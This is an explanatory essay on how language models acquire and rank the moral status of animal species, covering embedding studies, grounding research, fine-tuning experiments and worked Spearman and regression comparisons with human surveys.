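In the experiment by Bastian and colleagues, students saw slightly less mind in a cow or sheep when they were about to eat its meat. A model doesn't eat, so expecting a meal can't affect its ratings. It might rate the cow lower if the prompt described a hungry diner, but only because it had learned from text how hungry diners talk.

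### The trace each driver leaves

People who live with an animal tend to give it a name, call it "he" or "she" and write about it as an individual. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) summarizes work by Takeshita and colleagues, who tested whether such wording affects the predictions of models that fill in a missing word, such as Google's BERT. They compared sentences with openings like "She is a pig who is" and "It is a pig that is". BERT gave obscenities a higher probability in the sentences with "it" and "that".

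Contact can also teach people things that most texts leave out. According to *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, sighted adults in industrialized societies rely heavily on appearance to judge how similar two animals are. Experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on how animals behave and where they fit in their environment. A model trained mainly on text by sighted adults in industrialized societies would pick up their emphasis on appearance.

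Text should readily show which animals people find cute or dangerous, because people often say so with a single adjective. Recipes, menus and price reports show which animals people eat. English has separate words for pigs and pork, but "chicken" and "shrimp" name both the animal and the food, so a model learns about both from the same word. This might contribute to the low rank of shrimp, although no test has isolated the effect.

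Feelings that people recognize from an animal's face probably leave the least trace in text. A writer will usually say that a dog looked frightened without describing its ears and mouth, so the model gets the interpretation without the evidence. Its training text will also contain few such sentences about fish, whose faces people find harder to read.

### From neighbouring words to moral verdicts

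Word embeddings, an older language technology, make it easier to see how such traces become judgements. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

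*Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022) applied this measure to GloVe, a word embedding trained on Wikipedia and news text. It compared the names of seven farmed animals (hog, pig, cow, calf, chicken, goat and sheep) and six other animals (dog, cat, rabbit, mouse, parrot and deer) with pairs of opposites such as "cute" and "ugly" or "love" and "hate". The farmed animals were mostly closer to negative words such as "ugly", "primitive" and "hate", while dogs, cats and parrots were closer to "cute" and "love".

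They also tested Word2Vec, another kind of embedding, in versions trained on Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter. They measured how close 20 positive adjectives, including "friendly", "intelligent" and "charming", were to six words for humans, six for non-farmed animals and six for farmed animals. In all three versions, the words for humans were closest to the adjectives and those for farmed animals were furthest.

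These distances don't necessarily reflect what writers think of the animals. "Pig" and "cow" are also insults for people, which could pull both words towards "ugly". "Cattle" often appears in trade reports, where writers have little reason to use the word "charming". An embedding of this kind has only one vector per word, so it can't separate these uses.

Models that continue whole sentences gave answers closer to a judgement. Hagendorff and colleagues asked GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT's models, what various animals are good for. Dogs were good for "companionship, hunting, herding, protection", dolphins for "swimming, jumping, saving people, being smart" and pigs for "pork, bacon, ham, sausages". The question invites answers about use, and the researchers' example answers listed meat among the things sheep are good for. But the researchers used the same examples for every species,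 so the examples don't explain why GPT-3 described only some animals as food.

The researchers also gave GPT-3 scenes that offered no basis for an answer, such as a dog and a pig playing in a meadow, and asked which animal is slaughtered. In seven of nine, it named only the farmed animal. BERT similarly filled in "slaughtered" in sentences about chickens, pigs and turkeys. These answers are accurate about what happens to farmed animals in Western countries, so they show that the models had learned about the practice but are not evidence of approval.

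Delphi is a model trained on people's moral judgements of everyday situations. It labelled killing a cat or a dog as wrong, even if killing the dog is culturally accepted, but killing a chicken, cow or pig as okay. It also labelled killing a pig in a slaughterhouse as "ok" and killing one on the street as "cruel". A pig's mind is the same in both places, so these answers fit the way people talk about the two events better than they fit any fixed value for pigs.

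### Which human beliefs an embedding contains

To combine drivers as people do, a model first needs information about how people rate each species on them. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested whether GloVe's word vectors contain such ratings. To get a scale for size, they subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences. An animal's position on the scale depends on the inner product of its vector and this average, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

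In an invented example with two numbers per word instead of GloVe's 300, "small" is (1, 2) and "large" is (4, 3). Subtracting "small" from "large" gives the size scale, (3, 1). A horse at (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11, and a mouse at (1, 2) scores 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so the horse ranks as larger.

Grand and colleagues compared the results for 34 animals with ratings from 25 people per feature. They also calculated how often people and GloVe put a pair of animals in the same order, which would happen about half the time by chance.

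| Feature | Correlation with people's ratings | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Wetness | 0.79 | 76% |
| Gender (how masculine or feminine the animal seems) | 0.70 | 73% |
| Size | 0.67 | 74% |
| Danger | 0.60 | 70% |
| Speed | 0.36 (not significant) | 62% |
| Intelligence | 0.08 (not significant) | 55% |
| Weight | 0.07 (not significant) | 51% |
| Loudness | −0.08 (not significant) | 48% |

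Danger, which can lower an animal's moral status, was fairly easy to recover, but intelligence, one of the influences on moral status that surveys have studied most, was not. So a ranking that relied only on these scales could reflect people's fear of animals but not their beliefs about animals' intelligence.

The result for weight suggests that the method may be at fault, because people's ideas of an animal's size and weight must be closely related. "Heavy" and "light" have many uses unrelated to mass, and people may say "stupid" more often of one another than of animals. The same intelligence scale worked for first names, professions and sports, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.65. The text may therefore contain people's views of animal intelligence in a form that this scale missed. A modern language model can also learn from explicit statements, such as an article on how crows solve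 puzzles, instead of relying on which words tend to appear together.

### What people learn about animals without seeing them

Studies of people born blind can show how much can be learned about animals without sight. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and color. The blind and sighted adults' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for color.

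This was the opposite of what we would expect if blind people mainly remembered descriptions, because color was the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants gave their color groups short, consistent labels ("white", "black and white"), but their labels for shapes were long and varied. Kim, Elli and Bedny conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not what color they are.

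Blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Between 30% and 50% of them said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while more than 95% of sighted participants said these animals have skin. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich differed most in shape from the other two, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only mammal, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot.

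Language models draw on far more text than any person and can correctly report the colors of many common objects. But a model might fill gaps in the same way, by treating an animal it has read little about as a typical member of its class. The comparison with blind people also covers only sight. Blind people can stroke a dog, hear it whimper and enjoy eating pork, so their knowledge can't show how much someone would know without contact and appetite too.

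### Ratings of pleasantness, taste and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as how good or exciting a thing is, were not about particular bodily experiences. Six were about how strongly people experience the thing through different senses, and five were about how much they experience it through actions with different parts of the body.

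The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first seven dimensions, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sense and movement results.

The 2023 preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* reports a correlation of more than 0.90 between people's ratings and those of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for how good or bad a thing is, the dimension closest to liking. For movement of the feet and legs, the correlation was only 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. Although GPT-4 has never tasted anything, it agreed with individual people about taste as well as they agreed with one another.

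Text therefore seems to convey people's likes and dislikes quite well, so models could plausibly learn which animals people prefer without ever encountering one. But the words ranged from "flower" to "freedom", and a model could match people on such a varied list and still disagree with them about whether a toad is nicer than an eel.

Training can also improve the weaker ratings without giving a model any senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues which suggests that models give substantially better sensory and movement ratings after further training on some of people's ratings. The models learn more about the results of human experience from these ratings.

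A good match on ratings may not carry over to other tasks. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of concepts, and found that 21 models differed greatly from people in how they ground abstract concepts in experience. But it also found internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life in Google's Gemma models. If the same pattern holds for animals, a model could give human-like ratings of a pig's feelings when asked, but not mention those feelings when planning a pork barbecue.

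### Frequency of mention and familiarity

The number of times an animal appears in the training text is the most obvious substitute for familiarity. Ranking animals by this number may come close to ranking them by how familiar they are to people. Kim, Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted people to rate their familiarity with 94 animals from 1 to 4. Blind people gave lower ratings on average (2.58 compared with 3.26), but the two groups' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.82. People evidently do not need sight to agree on which animals are familiar, and could learn much of that order from conversation, books and broadcasts. The lower average may mean that blind people know the animals less well, or only that they used the scale differently.

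Word frequency is a poor measure of familiarity when people talk about an animal without dealing with it as an animal. A word count gives equal weight to mentions of a pet hen, a box of nuggets and a report on egg prices. If an embedding ignores capital letters, the count also combines turkey the bird with Turkey the country. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked GPT-3 what chickens are good for, it answered "eggs, meat, clucking, being eaten". More text of this kind would mostly teach a model about chickens as food.

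People tend to like things they see often. This tendency has no clear equivalent in next-word prediction, which rewards a model for predicting what people write about chickens, favorable or not. Even if a model had an exact equivalent, it might not explain much of the model's ranking, since familiarity predicts little of people's concern for animals once researchers account for cuteness.

None of the studies described here compared how often an animal appears in training text with the moral status a model gives it. A useful test would count mentions of each species separately as a companion, as food, as a pest and as a wild animal. Comparing how well the total count and the share of mentions about food predict a model's ratings would show whether the ratings depend more on how often people write about an animal or on how they use it.

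### Little-known and invented species

An unfamiliar species makes it harder for a model to copy a ranking, because few people have written about how much the animal matters. Gradidge used tree kangaroos with human participants for a similar reason. With an invented species, there would be no ranking to copy.

Kim, Elli and Bedny mention an invented animal from J. K. Rowling's books, the Clabbert, which looks like a cross between a monkey and a frog. A reader can picture it by combining what they know of monkeys, frogs and the color green. A model could likewise work out a moral rank for a new animal from its description, but none of the model tests described so far used an invented animal.

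A test could describe the same invented small, sociable animal as a mammal to some copies of a model and as a fish to others, while keeping its stated capacity for pain the same. Other versions could say that people keep it as a pet, eat it or fear its bite. Any change in the model's rating would come from the factor that changed. Giving the same descriptions to human participants would show whether each factor affects their ratings to a similar degree. The model's ratings would still depend on its training text about mammals and fish in general, but that text would contain no opinions about the invented species.

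### Training text that changes a model's views

Researchers can also test the influence of text directly, by training a model on more of it. For *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about situations such as an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft. The passages in each pair were meant to differ in only one of ten features, such as whether they used emotional words. For each feature, the researchers trained one copy of a model on 100 passages that had the feature and another copy on the 100 matching passages that lacked it, and repeated this five times.

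They used two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, that had gone through pretraining but not post-training. After the extra training, they measured the probability each model assigned to two answers to each of 50 questions about animal welfare. One answer favored the animals, and the other acknowledged the concern in much the same vocabulary but rejected the conclusion. A model's score was the first answer's average log probability per token minus the second's, so a higher score means a stronger preference for the answer that favors animals.

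| Feature of the training text | Effect on Llama's score | Effect on Mistral's score |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.19 | not significant |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Emotion words | +0.17 | not significant |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.16 | not significant |
| Storytelling | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Severe harm | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Events happening now | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| First person | not significant | not significant |
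| Concrete sensory detail | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Hedging, such as "possibly" | −0.14 | −0.10 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models learn a position from text when the writer asserts it, but learn only the scene from a description. They contrast this with research on people, whose attitudes change more when they are absorbed in a concrete story than when they are given a direct argument. If they are right, a detailed description of the sound of an animal's claws on metal raises a model's concern less than a plain statement that leaving the animal there is cruel, even though the description is closer to what contact with the animal would provide.

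However, some pairs differ in content as well as style, so a model trained on the moral version is also exposed to a different view. In the moral version of one pair, neglecting a trapped animal is a form of cruelty. In the neutral version, the reason to remove it is the risk of obstruction and contamination, which is unrelated to the animal's interests.

Despite the positive effects, some of these texts made Llama favor animals less than it had before the extra training. Both models initially preferred the answer favoring animals on 48 of the 50 questions, and Llama's average score was 0.77. Training on text with emotion words lowered that score to 0.66, and training on the matching text without them lowered it to 0.49. The emotion words therefore preserved more of Llama's existing preference but did not strengthen it. Training on text with moral vocabulary raised the score to 0.89.

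The experiment suggests one way that text could lead models to rank some species above others, though it did not test such rankings. Pet owners often say that they love their dogs, while instructions for cooking shrimp seldom include an opinion about the shrimp. If the effects hold in pretraining, which involves far more text, a model could absorb more concern for dogs than for shrimp even if it read about both equally often.

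### Images and post-training

Many current models also learn from images, so they come closer to having sight than to having appetite or contact. In the preprint by Xu and colleagues, the correlation between model and human ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, which had also learned from images. GPT-4 tended to improve more on dimensions more closely related to vision (a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 dimensions). OpenAI has published little about the other differences between the two models, so images may not account for all of the gain.

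Images also reflect people's choices about what to photograph. Hagendorff and colleagues found that popular image collections mostly show cows, pigs and chickens outdoors, although most of these animals live in crowded factory farms. One collection, ImageNet, showed some species of crab and lobster almost only in kitchens and restaurants. A model trained on such pictures would associate these species mainly with food.

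Hagendorff and colleagues tested five image classifiers trained on ImageNet with 100 photographs each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs. All five recognized the factory-farmed animals less well, and in four of them the differences in accuracy ranged from 21% to 46%. Crowding and poor light may have made those photographs harder for any classifier. Recognizing a hen is much simpler than recognizing that she is frightened. The experiment did not test whether image training gives models anything like a person's response to an animal's face.

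Post-training then adds the developers' choices to what the model learned from text and images. These choices can affect a model's responses about animals even when the developers have another aim, as with the safety training that lowered some models' ratings of animals' minds. Brazilek and Dunn cite a study by Brazilek and Seawell in which training a model to be helpful weakened a concern for animals that earlier training had given it. The preference for animals in Llama and Mistral, by contrast, existed before any post-training.

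Pretraining could therefore set the order of a chatbot's species ranking while post-training sets its overall level of concern, or post-training could change both. Asking a model the same questions about species before and after post-training would help separate their effects. The questions would have to work for a model that only continues text. Brazilek and Dunn did this by comparing the probabilities of two ready-made answers.

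## Calculating how closely a model's ranking matches a human one

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. For ChatGPT 4's ranking of cow, pig, chicken and shellfish, the correlation ranges from 0 to 0.8, depending on the prompt, the human survey, and how researchers treat people who refused to name a number. A longer list of animals can produce a high correlation even if a model and people disagree about every close comparison.

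### Spearman's rank correlation

To calculate the correlation, researchers rank the n species from 1 (highest moral status) to n (lowest) in each list. For each species, d is the difference between its two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. If the two orders are identical, every d is 0 and ρ (rho) is 1. ρ is −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and it averages 0 for unrelated orders. Because the formula squares the differences, one species three places out counts as much as nine species each one place out.

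The more common Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and measures how closely they fit a straight line. *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, a 2025 comparison of models' and people's ratings of words, calculates both. Values far from the average influence Pearson's correlation most, while Spearman's may emphasize small differences between values near the middle.

### Two human surveys and ChatGPT 4

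Slate Star Codex's *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019) reports a small survey by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog. Alexander asked users of the social network Tumblr roughly how many of each animal equal one adult human in moral value, so a smaller number means a higher moral status. Fifty people answered. A reader called Tibbar then ran a similar survey of 263 people on Mechanical Turk, paying them three cents each.

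| Median number equal to one human | Tibbar | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1 | 7 |
| Chimpanzee | 2 | 5 |
| Cow | 3 | 50 |
| Pig | 5 | 35 |
| Chicken | 25 | 500 |
| Lobster | 60 | 4,000 |

Four of the animals in Tibbar's survey also appear in the ChatGPT 4 averages that Ghose and colleagues published, if shrimp is substituted for lobster. ChatGPT 4 graded its own answers, which averaged 73 for cows, 72 for chickens, 70 for pigs and 67 for shrimp across six perspectives.

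| | Rank in Tibbar's survey | Rank in ChatGPT 4's scores | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pig | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lobster or shrimp | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8. Alexander's respondents put pigs above cows, which raises the sum to 6 and lowers ρ to 0.4.

When the model answered on behalf of public opinion, chickens scored 57, cows 54, pigs 45 and shrimp 23. This order gives a ρ of 0.4 with Tibbar's survey and 0.2 with Alexander's. Asking for public opinion halved both correlations, but neither survey represents the public. In Alexander's, 80% of respondents had heard the moral case for eating beef instead of chicken, and only 28% said they were not vegetarian at all.

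The surveys and the scores also measure different things. Survey respondents said how many animals equal a human, while the scores measure how far a model's answers, many of them about food and farming, consider the animal's perspective. This difference could explain some of the disagreement.

### How little four species show

Four species can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a model that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ranking perfectly. Four of the 24 orders give a correlation of 0.8 or higher, and nine give 0.4 or higher. So none of the correlations above is good evidence about whether ChatGPT 4 ranks animals as people do.

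Much of the agreement also comes from shellfish, which rank last in every list. Without them, ChatGPT 4's average scores correlate at 0.5 with Tibbar's survey and −0.5 with Alexander's. For the public-opinion scores, the correlations drop to −0.5 and −1, so those scores rank chicken, cow and pig in the exact reverse of Alexander's order. Ranking shellfish last, which is an easy placement, is enough to make that correlation positive.

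The average scores for cows and pigs differ by only three points out of 100, but the two animals are two ranks apart in Spearman's correlation because chickens fall between them. Rounded to the nearest ten, all four averages are tied at 70. To guard against giving such small differences too much weight, *Psycholinguistic Word Features* also calculates correlations on rounded ratings.

Ranking more species would make chance agreement less likely. When two rankings are unrelated, Spearman's ρ has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(n − 1), where n is the number of species. This is 0.58 for four species and 0.19 for 30.

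### The same order with very different values

Two groups can rank animals in nearly the same order but give them very different values, as the two human surveys do. Their rankings of the six animals differ only in the order of elephants and chimpanzees and the order of cows and pigs, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.89. But Alexander's median for lobsters is 67 times Tibbar's, and the medians for chickens differ 20-fold. The geometric mean of the gaps across all six animals is about 12-fold.

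In *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*, Sleegers and Moss (2023) traced much of the difference to people who refused to give a number. Alexander had let respondents leave an animal blank or enter 99999, meaning "basically infinity", while Tibbar had offered neither option. Sleegers and Moss reanalyzed both surveys and ran a third, with 526 US respondents, for the research organization Rethink Priorities. These respondents could write "no number" if they thought no number of an animal would equal a human.

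| Median number equal to one human | Alexander, refusals counted | Alexander, refusals dropped | Rethink Priorities, refusals counted | Rethink Priorities, refusals dropped | Tibbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cow | 50 | 45 | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| Pig | 35 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Chicken | 500 | 178 | 1,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Lobster | 4,000 | 405 | 1,000 | 75 | 100 |

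(Tibbar's medians for chickens and lobsters differ from those in the earlier table, probably because Sleegers and Moss recoded unusual answers differently.)

Counting a refusal as a number higher than any other gives medians fairly close to Alexander's, and dropping refusals gives medians close to Tibbar's. Alexander accepted this explanation in Slate Star Codex's *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number*. It works well for lobsters, where dropping refusals shrinks the gap between Alexander's and Tibbar's medians to about fourfold, but badly for cows, where a 15-fold gap remains. Differences between the samples may account for the gap for cows. Tibbar did not record where respondents lived, but 11% of those in another of Tibbar's surveys were in India, where many people consider cows sacred.

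Both ways of handling refusals can bias the ranking. If 95% of people refuse to name a number of lobsters, a median that leaves them out describes only the 5% who value lobsters most. The medians for different animals then describe different groups of people. Counting refusals avoids this, but it treats everyone who refuses as valuing the animal less than anyone who gives a number, when some may think that human and animal lives can't be compared.

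Whether refusals are counted also changes how well ChatGPT 4 appears to match people. When they are counted, cows and pigs tie in the Rethink Priorities survey, as do chickens and lobsters. Tied species each get the average of their ranks. The short formula for Spearman's ρ is exact only without ties, so ρ is then calculated as the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

| Human survey | ρ with ChatGPT 4's average scores | ρ with its "public opinion" scores |
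|---|---|---|
| Tibbar | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Alexander | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rethink Priorities, refusals dropped | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rethink Priorities, refusals counted | 0.45 | 0 |

### What a median hides

The medians also don't show how much people disagree. Depending on the animal, 14.1% to 32.8% of Rethink Priorities' respondents said that one animal equals one human, and 18.3% to 31.6% said that no number of the animals would equal one human. The table shows the spread of the other answers. For example, 40% of respondents said that ten pigs or fewer equal a human.

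| Percentile of respondents | Chimpanzees | Pigs | Chickens | Lobsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 1 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 40th | 2 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 50th (median) | 4 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60th | 5 | 300 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 80th | 40.6 million | no number | no number | no number |

If slightly more respondents had refused to value chickens or had called them equal to humans, the median could have changed tenfold. A model that always answered 50 for pigs would match the median, but its answers would resemble those of few respondents. Comparing the full spread of answers would show this difference, but the model would have to answer in the role of many different people, since repeated answers to one prompt don't represent a population.

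People disagree about the order too. Tibbar counted how many of the 263 answers fit each possible order of the six animals and humans. The most common order fit 97 answers, and about 29 of those fit every order, mostly because they gave every species the same value. So a model's ranking that matched the most common order would still conflict with most respondents' answers on at least one pair of species.

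### Agreement between people as the ceiling

People disagree with one another, so a model shouldn't have to match them perfectly. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to using models to rate words, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) treat the correlation between different sets of human ratings as the threshold for humanlike performance. They consider human ratings reliable when this correlation is about 0.8 or 0.9. If a model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another, replacing a random person's rating with the model's would not meaningfully change the average.

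Averages are steadier than single answers because individual quirks cancel out. Conde and colleagues note that models sometimes correlate better with the human average than individual people do. The agreement between two groups' averages is therefore a fair upper limit on how closely a model's average ranking can be expected to match the human one. Researchers can estimate this limit from one survey by splitting the respondents at random into two halves, ranking the species separately in each, and comparing the two rankings. They then compare the model with one half at a time.

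Comparing surveys shows how much agreement to expect between populations, whereas splitting one survey shows this only within a single population. Over six animals, the Rethink Priorities medians (with refusals counted) have a correlation of 0.97 with Tibbar's survey and 0.91 with Alexander's, and those two surveys have a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Over the four animals used to test ChatGPT 4, the correlation between Tibbar's and Alexander's surveys is only 0.8. The model's best result matches that level of agreement, but a random order would do at least as well one time in six.

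### Why a list from chimpanzees to ants gives a high correlation

A model can also get the highest possible score because the test is easy. Alexander ran the original survey to see whether the value people place on an animal follows the number of neurons in its cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The human count is 2.6 times the chimpanzee's, 2.9 times the elephant's, 38 times the pig's, 53 times the cow's, 320 times the chicken's and 160,000 times the lobster's. (Lobsters have no cortex, so their figure is presumably based on all their neurons.) Ranking the animals by neuron count alone gives exactly the order of Alexander's medians, so ρ is 1.

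By this measure, neuron counts match Alexander's respondents better than Tibbar's respondents do, although they contain no information about which animals people love, fear or eat. The values add little to the match, since Sleegers and Moss found similarly high correlations with neuron count after replacing them with a ranking from 1 to 6. Almost any two measures that rank apes highest and invertebrates lowest will correlate highly.

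An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose people rank three mammals first, then three birds, three fish and three insects. A model gets the four groups in the right order but reverses the three species within each. Each group adds 8 to Σd², for a total of 32:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 32) ÷ (12 × 143) = 0.89

The model's ranking differs from the human one on all 12 pairs of species from the same group, yet its correlation with the human ranking is as high as the one between the two human surveys. The rankings match on the other 54 pairs only because both put mammals above birds, birds above fish and fish above insects. A more useful test would report agreement within each group separately, such as how often both rankings put two mammals in the same order.

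Species whose drivers conflict are especially informative, because different ways of ranking animals put them in different places.

| Species | Likely place if perceived mind matters most | Likely place if use, familiarity and fear matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | close to dogs | close to chickens |
| Rat | with other mammals | with pigeons and other pests |
| Octopus | close to wolves | close to squid |
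| Wolf | close to dogs | well below dogs |

These places are predictions based on the human surveys described earlier. For example, the conservation workers gave wolves and octopuses the same average consciousness rating. If a model ranks pigs near dogs while people rank them near chickens, that difference is better evidence of what drives the model's ranking than its agreement with people that pigs and dogs rank above ants.

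### A regression for people and a regression for models

Even a perfect match on these species wouldn't prove driver agreement, which also depends on how much weight each factor gets. A regression can estimate the weights:

concern = a + b₁ × mind + b₂ × familiarity + b₃ × edibility

Researchers would fit this equation once to people's average ratings of each species and once to a model's ratings of the same species. The first regression would use people's ratings of mind, familiarity and edibility, and the second would use the model's. Driver agreement would mean that b₁, b₂ and b₃ are similar in both.

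The two equations can also show why a particular species ranks differently. The numbers here are invented, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 40 + 0.5 × mind + 0.1 × familiarity − 0.4 × edibility | 40 + 0.5 × mind + 0.1 × familiarity − 0.1 × edibility |
| Pig's mind, familiarity and edibility | 70, 70, 90 | 80, 70, 90 |
| Concern for the pig | 46 | 78 |

Putting the model's higher rating of the pig's mind into the people's equation gives the pig a score of 51. The difference in mind ratings therefore explains 5 points of the 32-point gap. The other 27 come from the smaller weight of edibility in the model's scores.

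*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, a 2025 study of how people perceive AI systems, uses regressions to predict how far people see something as a moral patient from how much agency and experience they think it has. One regression covers all 26 entities in the study, including a toddler and a plate, and tests whether perceived agency and experience have different effects for AI systems than for everything else. Researchers could adapt this test by combining human and model ratings in one regression and checking whether perceived agency and experience affect models' ratings of moral status differently from people's.

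The regressions should compare species, not respondents, because a model's repeated answers to one question are not separate participants. Different people should rate mind and moral concern, because someone who rates everything highly would make the two seem connected. For models, Conde and colleagues recommend an independent query for each item. Researchers who give a model a whole list can repeat it in a different order to check whether earlier answers influence later ones. A correlation below 0.96 between the two sets of ratings suggests that they do.

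Researchers should fit separate regressions for care and killing, because in the Portuguese photograph survey edibility strongly predicted only the answers about killing. People have already rated the survey's 120 photographs on all these drivers, and a model that accepts images could rate the same photographs.

Familiarity is the hardest driver to match. Conde and colleagues found that models' ratings of how familiar English words are correlated with people's at 0.8, rising to 0.9 after further training on human ratings. But a model's familiarity rating for hens is probably an estimate of how well people know hens. Researchers could add the number of times each animal appears in the training text as a separate predictor. Further training on human ratings would defeat the purpose here, because the model would learn the answers it is being compared with.

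No published study appears to have run this pair of regressions on animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues come closest. They gave seven models three measures that people had already answered and compared the answers, but they didn't ask the models to rate each animal's mind, familiarity and edibility, so their results can't show whether the weights match. For future work, they suggest conjoint analysis, in which researchers independently vary attributes such as capacity for suffering, cuteness, usefulness and legal status, and estimate how much each one changes a model's choices.

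### Keeping published answers out of the test

A model may match a published survey because its training text included the results. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading such a match can be. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's moral ratings of 464 scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed the meaning of each by altering a word or two.

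One scenario described closing an elevator door before an elderly neighbor could get in. People rated this −2.36 on average, where negative numbers mean immoral, and GPT-4 rated it −3.47. When the neighbor was changed to an elderly mosquito, people's average rose to 1.22, but GPT-4's rating rose only to −3.28, even though the difference between humans and insects is one of the largest in any human ranking of species.

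GPT-4 did respond to some changes in wording. When "broke the hand of a wounded combatant" became "took the hand", its rating rose by 1.35 points, slightly more than people's ratings did. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may distinguish such sentences more reliably. Even so, a high correlation on well-known questions doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to new ones as people do.

Conde and colleagues recommend collecting new human ratings, which can't yet be in any model's training text. A new animal survey could add species that earlier surveys left out and reword the questions. Researchers can instead use ratings published after a model's training data ends, although outsiders can't verify the date a developer gives. They can also search the training text of fully open models for the survey itself, but these models tend to be less capable than commercial ones.

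Testing a model on both the 120 published animals and new ones would help to detect copying. If the model matched people much better on the published animals than on equally difficult new ones, it would probably have learned some of the published ratings.
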